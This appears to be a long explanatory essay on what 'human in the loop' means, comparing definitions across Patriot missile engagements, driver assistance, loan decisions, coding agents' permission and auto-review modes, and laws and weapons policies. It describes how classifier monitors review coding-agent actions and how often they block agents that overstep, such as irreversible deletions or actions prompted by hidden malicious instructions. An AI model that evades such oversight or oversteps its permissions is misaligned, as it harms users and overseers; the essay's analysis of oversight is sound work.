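The operator-state column uses Merat and colleagues' two tests, control and monitoring. They wrote these for drivers, so in the other cases "physical control" has to mean deciding what the system does next. The broad column uses Meng's definition, with "needs human intervention" taken to mean that the process can't finish without it. The table gives both answers where taking "needs" to mean "is unsafe without" would change the result. The narrow column follows Baum and Laux, who classify people only in relation to a stated process, so the first column names a process.

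| System and process | Operator-state | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode: one launch | In if the operator is following events, otherwise out | Yes | In |
| Patriot, automatic mode: one launch | On if the operator is following events, otherwise out | No, or yes if unsafe without a person | On |
| Car with supervised driver assistance: steering and speed | On if the driver is monitoring, otherwise out | No, or yes if unsafe without a person | On |
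| Loan officer who signs off a recommendation: one loan | In if the officer understands the case, otherwise out | Yes | In |
| Worker who labels training data: building and using a model | Hardly applies | Yes | In for the labelling, neither in nor on for the model's later decisions |
| Coding agent with an approval prompt: one action | In if the user understands the request, otherwise out | Yes | In |
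| Coding agent with prompts off: one action | On if the user is watching, otherwise out | No, or yes if unsafe without a person | On, if the user can still step in |

All the definitions agree on the three rows where somebody has to approve a launch, a loan or an agent's action, as long as that person is paying attention.

### Patriot's two modes and the 2003 shootdowns

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) calls the semi-automatic mode, which waits for an operator's authorisation, in-the-loop control. It treats the automatic mode, which fires unless an operator halts it, as on-the-loop control, so his labels match the narrow column. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, so even someone who has authorised a launch still has a veto.

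Whether Patriot's automatic mode needs a person to be safe depends on the target. Its control logic came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. But ballistic missiles come in too fast for people to take a direct part in each engagement, and Hawley thinks operators who supervised too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

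During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a friendly British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Hawley does not state which mode that crew was using, but says the units involved in the F-18 incident were in automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified object. They don't say which incidents, but if both accounts are right, the Tornado shootdown is more likely than the F-18 one to be among them.

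The F-18 case is harder to classify than the table suggests. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But his batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18. Hawley says the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what the order would do.

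While the launchers were on standby, nothing could fire until somebody ordered them to ready. Read literally, the narrow definition puts the director in the loop of the launch because his order was necessary for it, while the operator-state definition puts him out of the loop because he had lost track of what the automation would do next. The table classifies automatic mode as "on" and so assumes that the launchers are ready to fire.

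### The driver, the loan officer and the labeller

Cars with Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to supervise them throughout. The standards body SAE International considers this person to be driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", as Kahn and colleagues quote it. This gives the driver a duty, which they may not carry out. In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot system and wrote afterwards that he had missed exits because he was immersed in emails or calls. At those moments he was out of the loop by the operator-state definition but on the loop by the narrow definition, because he could have taken the wheel.

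After a later change to these cars, their classification depends on how long a stretch of driving one considers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add alerts and checks to the steering feature, Autosteer. The update eventually suspends a driver's use of Autosteer if the driver repeatedly fails to show sustained attention. Autosteer makes each steering correction without waiting for the driver, so the driver may be on the loop for each correction. But a long journey on Autosteer seems to require the driver to respond from time to time, which may put the same driver in the loop for the journey as a whole.

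The loan officer seems clearly in the loop under the narrow definition, because no loan is granted or refused without the officer's signature. The classification changes if the lender drops the signature. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, classifies automated credit decisions as human-on-the-loop if people can override them afterwards, and as human-out-of-the-loop if they can't.

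Some writers would not use "human-in-the-loop" even for the version in which the officer signs. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, adopt Natarajan and colleagues' distinction and use "AI-in-the-loop" where a human keeps the final decision, which seems to describe the officer. But they also list "validator" among the human's roles in a human-in-the-loop system, and an officer who signs off a program's recommendation is a validator too. Because the signature looks the same in either case, their label would have to depend on how the officer works. An officer who studies the file and then consults the program has AI in the loop, while one who reads the program's answer and signs it is closer to their human in the loop.

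The broad and narrow definitions differ most clearly on the labeller. A model that learns from people's labels needs those people, so Meng's broad definition covers labelling. Under the narrow definition, the labeller is in the loop of producing labels, and of any training run that waits for them, but has no part in the finished model's decisions. The operator-state definition hardly applies, because the labeller isn't operating anything and, even when fully alert, may know nothing about the system that will use the labels.

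### Coding agents with and without prompts

A coding agent is a program that writes and runs code for a user. The row for an agent "with an approval prompt" is simpler than any real product, because developers do not make their agents request approval for every action. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but lets the agent read project files without asking. Codex asks less often by default. Its standard preset lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On the narrow definition, a Codex user with these settings is in the loop for network requests and on the loop for edits to the project.

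How many actions this leaves for the user to approve depends on the work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely, and the other 720 would have needed the user's approval under manual settings. The user would therefore have been in the loop for about 7% of the actions.

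Claude Code has two modes that switch off permission prompts, with opposite effects. The bypassPermissions mode carries out nearly everything immediately, while dontAsk refuses anything that would have needed a prompt. In dontAsk mode, the user decides in advance by listing what the agent may do, which fits what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control as long as the user can revise the list. In bypassPermissions mode, a user who is watching can switch the running session to another mode, so they are on the loop. A user who leaves the agent running and goes to bed is still on the loop by the narrow definition if they could have intervened, but out of it by the operator-state definition.

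Anthropic tells users to use bypassPermissions mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access, where the agent can't damage the host computer. If "needs" means "is unsafe without", the classification under the broad definition therefore depends on where the agent runs. An agent working on disposable files in a sealed container may not need a human, but the same agent probably would if it had access to a company's live database.

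Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described asking the user as the default, but more recent versions start in auto mode when a user opens a session in a terminal. Many actions still wait for approval, but the classifier gives it, so under the narrow definition the user is no longer in the loop for those actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex, but by default Codex sends requests to the user.

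How each of these products is classified therefore depends on its settings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task, tool or organisational policy. A company that says its coding agent has a human in the loop has to specify which settings the claim applies to.

### Necessary or only possible

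In the table's rows for automatic Patriot, the supervised car and the agent without prompts, a person can intervene but the system doesn't wait for them. Baum and Laux call this person on the loop, while Crootof and colleagues may count the same person as in it. The disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the system worked, so whoever writes a rule or a contract has to state whether "in the loop" means that the system must wait for a person to act.

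After that, an inspector can check the system by finding out what happens if nobody acts. In its auto and bypassPermissions modes, Claude Code still shows a terminal prompt before certain dangerous deletions, such as wiping the user's home directory, and rejects the command if nobody responds before a two-minute countdown ends. The deletion therefore needs a person's approval, although the countdown can look like a window for a veto. A Patriot in automatic mode, by contrast, launches the missile if the operator stays silent.

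Requiring a human act before every launch can also leave a weapon unable to respond in time. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from its controllers. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request authorisation, and that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. The units launched nothing more in that campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Anyone who stipulates that human approval must be necessary should therefore ask what will happen when there is no time to get it.

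### One decision, a whole mission or the system's life

The labeller is in the loop over the life of a model but takes no part in its individual decisions. Coding agents raise the same difficulty within a single task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. The user can then let it carry on in auto mode. If the plan leads to 200 edits, the user was in the loop for the task as a whole, because the work could not start without approval, but did not have to approve any of the edits.

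*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses prepositions partly to mark this difference in scale. In its scheme, a person "over" the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance rather than handling single decisions or exceptions. It recommends combining this role with the other two according to the stakes, for instance by requiring individual approval above a certain value. It also warns that a person over the loop sees harm to individuals late. A bank might find in its annual review that its program had refused too many creditworthy applicants, who would by then have gone without their loans.

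To settle such disagreements, writers have to state where the process begins and ends. Supporters of the broad and narrow definitions could both accept the sentence "The user approves the plan and every network request, but not the edits." The boundary should also suit the question, and a sensible rule is to choose a process that ends in the harm people are worried about. For an applicant who fears an unfair refusal, that process is the handling of one application, which excludes the person who labelled the training data. Someone investigating why the program refuses a whole group of applicants may need to include the labelling.

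The same rule helps with the F-18 case. If the process ends with the launch, it includes the tactical director's order. An inquiry limited to what the battery did after its launchers were ready would leave out that order, the human act that triggered the launch.

### A position or a promised quality

The narrow definition classifies a Patriot operator who studies every target the same way as one who confirms whatever the screen recommends. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Kahn and colleagues describe people in semi-automatic mode confirming objects that had been wrongly identified. Those people were in the loop by the narrow definition, but their confirmation didn't prevent the mistakes.

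A writer can define "human in the loop" as describing only a person's position, as Baum and Laux do. But organisations often mention the human to reassure people that somebody will catch errors, and that claim needs evidence. One way to test it is to mix known errors into the person's work and count how many they catch.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch harmful requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and treats the figure as a sign that reviewing can become a habit. That may be right, but most requests are probably harmless. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99%. A user who approved 970 would have refused 30, which could include all ten harmful requests or none of them, so judging the user's review requires knowing how many of the ten they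 refused.

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves and refuses actions. It approved about 99% of real requests. In tests with constructed examples, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, for instance by deleting something irreversibly, and 99.3% of those prompted by malicious instructions hidden in material the agent had read. Running the same test on users would help show whether their approval is a safeguard or a formality. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though Anthropic was comparing settings in its own product.

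A good result would apply only to similar people doing similar work, and the test would need to include errors they had not seen before. After 2003, the Army added situations like those shootdowns to Patriot training. Hawley reports that such incidents still occurred in later tests of the system's software, particularly when events were unscripted and operators faced something they had not trained for.

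## What laws and weapons policies ask of the human

Few of the laws and policies that people cite as requiring a human in the loop contain the phrase. They use words such as "solely", "effectively", "meaningful" and "appropriate", and a lender or an army that wants to comply has to work out what each word requires. It may require that nothing happen unless a person acts, or only that a person have the power to change what would otherwise happen. It may also require that the person be competent. Some wordings, read literally, require only that a person be present.

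The table sorts some of the main civilian rules in this way.

| Rule | What the wording requires | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22(1) | No significant decision based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions | A person's presence, though courts and regulators want more |
| EU data protection law, Article 22(3) | A right to human intervention under some of those exceptions | Switch |
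| EU expert guidelines of 2019 (voluntary) | A capability to intervene in every decision cycle | Switch, under the name "human in the loop" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | A system that people can effectively oversee | Switch, held by a competent overseer |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people who confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Two gates |
| UK data law of 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", or else safeguards | More than presence, or a switch |
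| Arizona insurance law of 2025 | A medical director who reviews each refusal of care | Gate, for refusals only |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

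The article restricts decisions made without a human reviewer, but it does not require companies to employ one. A lender may still let its program decide if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant has explicitly agreed, or if a law permits it and protects the applicant in other ways. In the first two cases, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If the program refused the loan, the refusal stands unless the person handling the complaint changes it.

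A lender that can't use an exception to Article 22 can put a person into every decision. Baum and Laux say the article naturally reads as requiring this kind of human in the loop. They also think its wording is weak, because "a perfunctory gate" can satisfy it. For example, the clerk who handles 400 refusals a day could meet the requirement.

European data protection authorities had already tried to close this gap. In guidelines revised in 2018, they wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, if a clerk routinely applies the program's scores without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

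The gap narrowed again in December 2023, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

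The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when granting or refusing the loan. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the court chose a different process when it applied Article 22 to the scoring. The lender's employee may still be in the loop of the loan, but nobody is in the loop of the scoring. Suppose two banks each receive low scores for 100 applicants. Employees at the first bank refuse 98 of them, while employees at the second read the files and refuse 60. A person signs every refusal at both banks, yet only the first clearly draws strongly on the score. The judgment sets no percentage, so a bank in between can't be sure whether it draws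 strongly on the score.

Baum and Laux mention the case in a footnote and treat the legal meaning of "decision" as separate from anyone's causal position. But the case bears on their complaint about Article 22, because a perfunctory human check at the bank may no longer keep the scoring outside the article.

### Article 14 and effective oversight

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines define human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, so a human must be able to intervene but does not have to. An operator who can halt each launch of a Patriot system in automatic mode would be in the loop under the guidelines, but on the loop under the definitions from the weapons debate.

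The guidelines define "on the loop" differently too, as the capability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor it in operation. This definition includes designers, whom Baum and Laux leave out. A third position, "human in command", covers overseeing the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and deciding when to use it. The experts added that in many cases intervening in every decision cycle is neither possible nor desirable.

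Article 14 is the main provision on human oversight in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and it doesn't use these labels. It applies to high-risk systems, which include programs for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. Their makers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

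None of these provisions requires the system to wait for a person before acting. A hiring program could reject applicants without any human action and still comply, as long as a competent person was watching and could reverse the rejections.

The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

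Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 demands more than Article 22. The test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas the test in Article 14 is whether the human was an effective overseer. So well-run oversight by a person on the loop may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22 seems to call for.

This comparison of the wording is convincing, but the difference in practice is smaller, because the authorities' guidelines also require a competent reviewer under Article 22. The two articles also help different people. A refused applicant can personally invoke Article 22 to have somebody look at the case, but has no such right under Article 14, which sets rules for how makers build the system. An overseer could do the job well across 10,000 applications without ever opening that applicant's.

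### Two people and a face match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a watch list. Before the user of such a system acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive separate verification for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

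This is a problem for Baum and Laux's view that human oversight always implies a role on the loop. They write that an overseer is not a necessary link in the default decision chain. The two verifiers are necessary links, because nobody may act on the match unless both confirm it. Yet the rule is part of an article headed "Human oversight", and it presents the two confirmations as an additional oversight measure.

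Baum and Laux don't discuss Article 14(5), but they could answer it in several ways. One is to consider only the narrower process of proposing a match. The system does this without the verifiers' help, so they stand outside that process and correct it. But under Baum and Laux's own definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate whenever the output has no effect without it, and a match that nobody may act on has very little effect.

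The verifiers are better described as both gates, because the law requires their confirmation, and overseers, because they are trained and able to reject a bad match. Baum and Laux explicitly allow one person to hold both roles. But here the verifiers oversee only by confirming or refusing matches, so it is hard to point to anything they do *on* the loop that they don't already do in it.

They could also say, correctly, that they never set out to explain the AI Act's own terms. They describe the Act as a starting point for a taxonomy with a wider use. Their claim is therefore easier to defend as a proposal for how people should use the word "oversight" than as an account of how EU law uses it. As the Act uses the word, a gate can count as oversight if competent people operate it.

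Requiring two people to verify a match may reduce the risk of rubber-stamping, depending on how alike their mistakes are. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches will get past both. If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure could be close to 10%. Separate checks stop one verifier from copying the other, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both.

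### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics).

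The word "meaningful" puts into statute what the European authorities had put into guidelines. A signature that never affects anything is a gate, but it would be hard to call meaningful. The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority would be enough, but it lets ministers decide later, by regulation and without a new Act, whether particular kinds of case count.

The same Act relaxed the main rule. Companies may now make many more significant decisions entirely by machine, with the strictest limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, a company must tell people about any significant decision made entirely by machine and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British law therefore requires a human to take part in fewer decisions, but its test for whether one did is stricter than the bare wording of Article 22.

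### American gates

Some American states have written rules for a single kind of decision, which makes it easier to be precise. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer can issue it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California has reserved such decisions for licensed physicians and other qualified professionals since January 2025, and Washington also has a physician-review law.

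Under the Arizona rule, an insurer's program may approve an operation by itself, but it can't refuse one. This fits the harm legislators had in mind, since wrongful approvals rarely hurt patients. The rule also requires the director who reviews a refusal to use independent judgment, which is much harder for an inspector to check than whether the director signed.

California legislators have tried to do something similar for dismissals. Their No Robo Bosses Act of 2025 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer that relied *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and gather other relevant information. This requirement addresses the problem of managers who approve whatever the system proposes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and its author introduced a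 new version in 2026.

Federal agencies use both kinds of wording. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes the Department of Homeland Security's September 2026 revision of its AI directive. The department still may not rely solely on AI output to arrest or search people, or to deny them government benefits. An officer who glanced at the output and agreed might satisfy that wording. But the directive also requires human oversight when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Like the SCHUFA test, this requirement depends on how much weight the output carries, so it still applies when a person signs off on the decision. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any of these requirements, including the prohibitions, where law and government-wide policy allow.

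The Pentagon's requirement for software is much simpler. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical to safety or security. The guidance treats AI-generated code as unverified input, and developers remain fully accountable for it.

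### Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although many people assume that it requires a human in the loop before a machine can kill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects a number of news reports on this point.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, does not use the words "in the loop." Its central sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this requirement concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate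 by itself.

On this reading, the directive does involve a gate, since the weapon does nothing until somebody activates it. But activation comes before the weapon selects its targets, and an autonomous weapon may then select and attack many of them without further human action.

The Congressional Research Service also matches the directive's categories with the familiar prepositions.

| Category | Who selects the target | Label | Senior review |
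|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while the operator can stop it | On the loop | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

The match is slightly inexact, because the Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch noted this broad usage in 2013.

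The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select either a single target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator instead tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because a model is a general class. In both cases, a human gives the order and the machine chooses which tank to hit first.

The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew follow procedures that maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only targets the crew have selected. So whether a weapon belongs to the category that the Congressional Research Service calls human in the loop can depend partly on how its crew use it.

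Most of the directive's other requirements concern preparation. Operators must be trained, and the controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, a distinction that the tactical director in the F-18 case had missed or forgotten. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, so this rule calls for operator input only when something has gone wrong.

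The directive specifically requires human decisions in approving the weapon itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. They must verify, among other things, that its design allows for appropriate human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A supervised gun that protects a base from incoming rockets doesn't need the review, presumably because it has to react quickly and fires at objects rather than people.

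That may also explain why the Pentagon has stricter approval rules for changing code than for engaging targets, since a code change can be put off until morning but defence against a rocket can't. But the exemption for urgent defence doesn't explain the whole policy, because the senior officials can also approve an autonomous weapon for attack.

Critics object mainly to the word "appropriate", which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the 2023 revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Paul Scharre, in notes on the revision for the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UnitedNations, so changing it would have been very significant. The US government had defended the vagueness in a 2018 white paper, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of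 judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

The categories have also drawn criticism. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks they need only an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Suppose such a program sends an officer 200 recommended targets and the officer approves a missile strike on each. The missiles count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected their targets. How much the officer contributed to the selection depends on the program and the time available, and the missiles' category describes neither.

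### Washington and Geneva in 2026

The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum contains little about the human's role. It uses the phrase "human oversight" once, to criticise competitors who have little regard for it. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That describes a means of intervening, such as an off switch. It also makes commanders accountable for lawful use at every level, but they could be accountable without approving any particular strike.

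The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it requires. Liang (2026) lists the conditions in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in it or stop what it is doing. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate data, and record how it selected its targets.

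Most of these conditions describe the machine. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not detail what the human judgment would look like. Both accounts can be right, because a weapon could have a stop button, a manual mode and a complete log while its operator had no time to judge anything.

For nuclear weapons, the committee chose a much firmer rule, which bans using AI for any decision to initiate a launch or detonation and leaves that decision to a human. The rule still covers only the last step. Liang notes that the text does not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill would prohibit.

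The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), whose stated purposes begin with a policy of "maximizing autonomy", so the committee was not trying to hold autonomy back. The House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but let it decide more of the answers. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's provisions would become law. Until they or similar provisions do, the requirement of human judgment rests on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, as long as it informs Congress within 30 days.

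Allies word their policies differently, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, lists several examples. A British defence publication calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the policy behind it refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies whether a weapon must wait for a person before it fires.

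States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva have had the same difficulty. A group of government experts is working by consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, and reports to a review conference in November 2026. Its draft texts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word many campaigners want. Consensus gives every participating state a veto, which favours phrases that governments can read in more than one way. In September 2025, 42 states told the group they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of its draft.

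### The case against loose wording

Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, made the best-known case that such rules do harm in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they take three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions. Others stress that officials keep their discretion and may overrule the algorithm. A third group calls for meaningful human input, for instance from people who understand the system and have the authority to depart from it. Crootof and colleagues note that the humans in these policies are sometimes in the loop and sometimes on the loop.

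Green found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and when they can overrule it, they don't reliably do so at the right times. If that is correct, the third approach fails along with the first, because calling for meaningful oversight doesn't make people able to provide it.

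The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. A rule meant to restrain a doubtful algorithm ends up legitimising it, because an agency that wants to use the algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the official is blamed rather than those who bought or built the system. Wilson and colleagues make a similar complaint about "humanwashing", but Green argues that the law itself provides the excuse.

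He proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency claims. The public could then review this justification before the agency went ahead. He called this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

Green's survey covers the text of policies, so it can't establish how officials behave under them. The claim that people oversee algorithms badly rests on other studies, many of them experiments. A flawed oversight rule may still be better than none. For example, an applicant whose age was mistyped is better off with an inattentive clerk than with no clerk, unless the agency was allowed to use the program because a clerk was present.

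Crootof and colleagues call the lawmakers' mistake the "MABA-MABA trap". The letters refer to old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", like those the Fitts report made popular. Policymakers fall into the trap when they respond to worries about what an algorithm can't do by adding a human. They reason that the program will be consistent and the human will understand context, so the two together will have both strengths.

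The reasoning fails because a human-machine system doesn't simply combine the abilities of the human and the machine. A benefits officer working alone might notice that a claimant's address is a women's refuge, and understand why there are no bank statements. The same officer, given a fraud score and a queue, may look only at the score. The officer still understands context but has little chance to use that understanding in the new job. Combining human and machine also creates problems that neither had alone, such as a handover at a bad moment.

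Crootof and colleagues show that the law also implicitly encourages, discourages or forbids a human in the loop, for example through liability rules. Article 22 of the GDPR may work this way. Lenders can avoid its restrictions by adding a person to the decision, so their lawyers may want a reviewer whom their engineers would never have asked for.

They propose that lawmakers decide what the human is for, and they list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, keeping the system running in an emergency, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility, slowing things down and preserving a job. These purposes call for different people. A reviewer who protects an applicant's dignity has to listen to the applicant, while one who corrects errors may do better working from a good data set without meeting the applicant.

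They also want regulators to treat the human and the machine as one system, citing railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. Such a regulator would look at staffing, training and the design of the controls. They criticise the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for failing to take this approach. The final Act is somewhat better by their standard, because it requires users of high-risk systems to appoint competent overseers and support them. It still doesn't specify which of the nine roles an overseer has, beyond reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

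### The case for open wording

The strongest reply to these critics is that one rule often has to cover systems with little in common. Article 14 applies to a program that marks exams and to AI in some medical devices. A school can hold back marks for a week while teachers check them, but a device that has to respond within a second can't wait for approval. A law that required human approval for both would ban the device or force its maker to pretend to comply. The American white paper makes the same point about weapons. Article 14 deals with this variety by requiring oversight that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

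Exact rules also go out of date. The Arizona law works because it covers one decision by one kind of company, and legislators could not write a law like that for every use of AI. Technical standards can supply the detail instead, and standards bodies can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. A standard for screening job applicants might specify how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, while one for medical devices might specify an alarm.

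This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody will supply the detail. European standards bodies fell behind on the standards for high-risk systems, which was a main reason for postponing the rules. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, each company will have to decide for itself what effective oversight means.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and left individual projects to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their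 project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once in use.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The officials said they needed more access to people who knew the guidelines. The division that helps teach them was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

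## What a person needs in order to oversee a system

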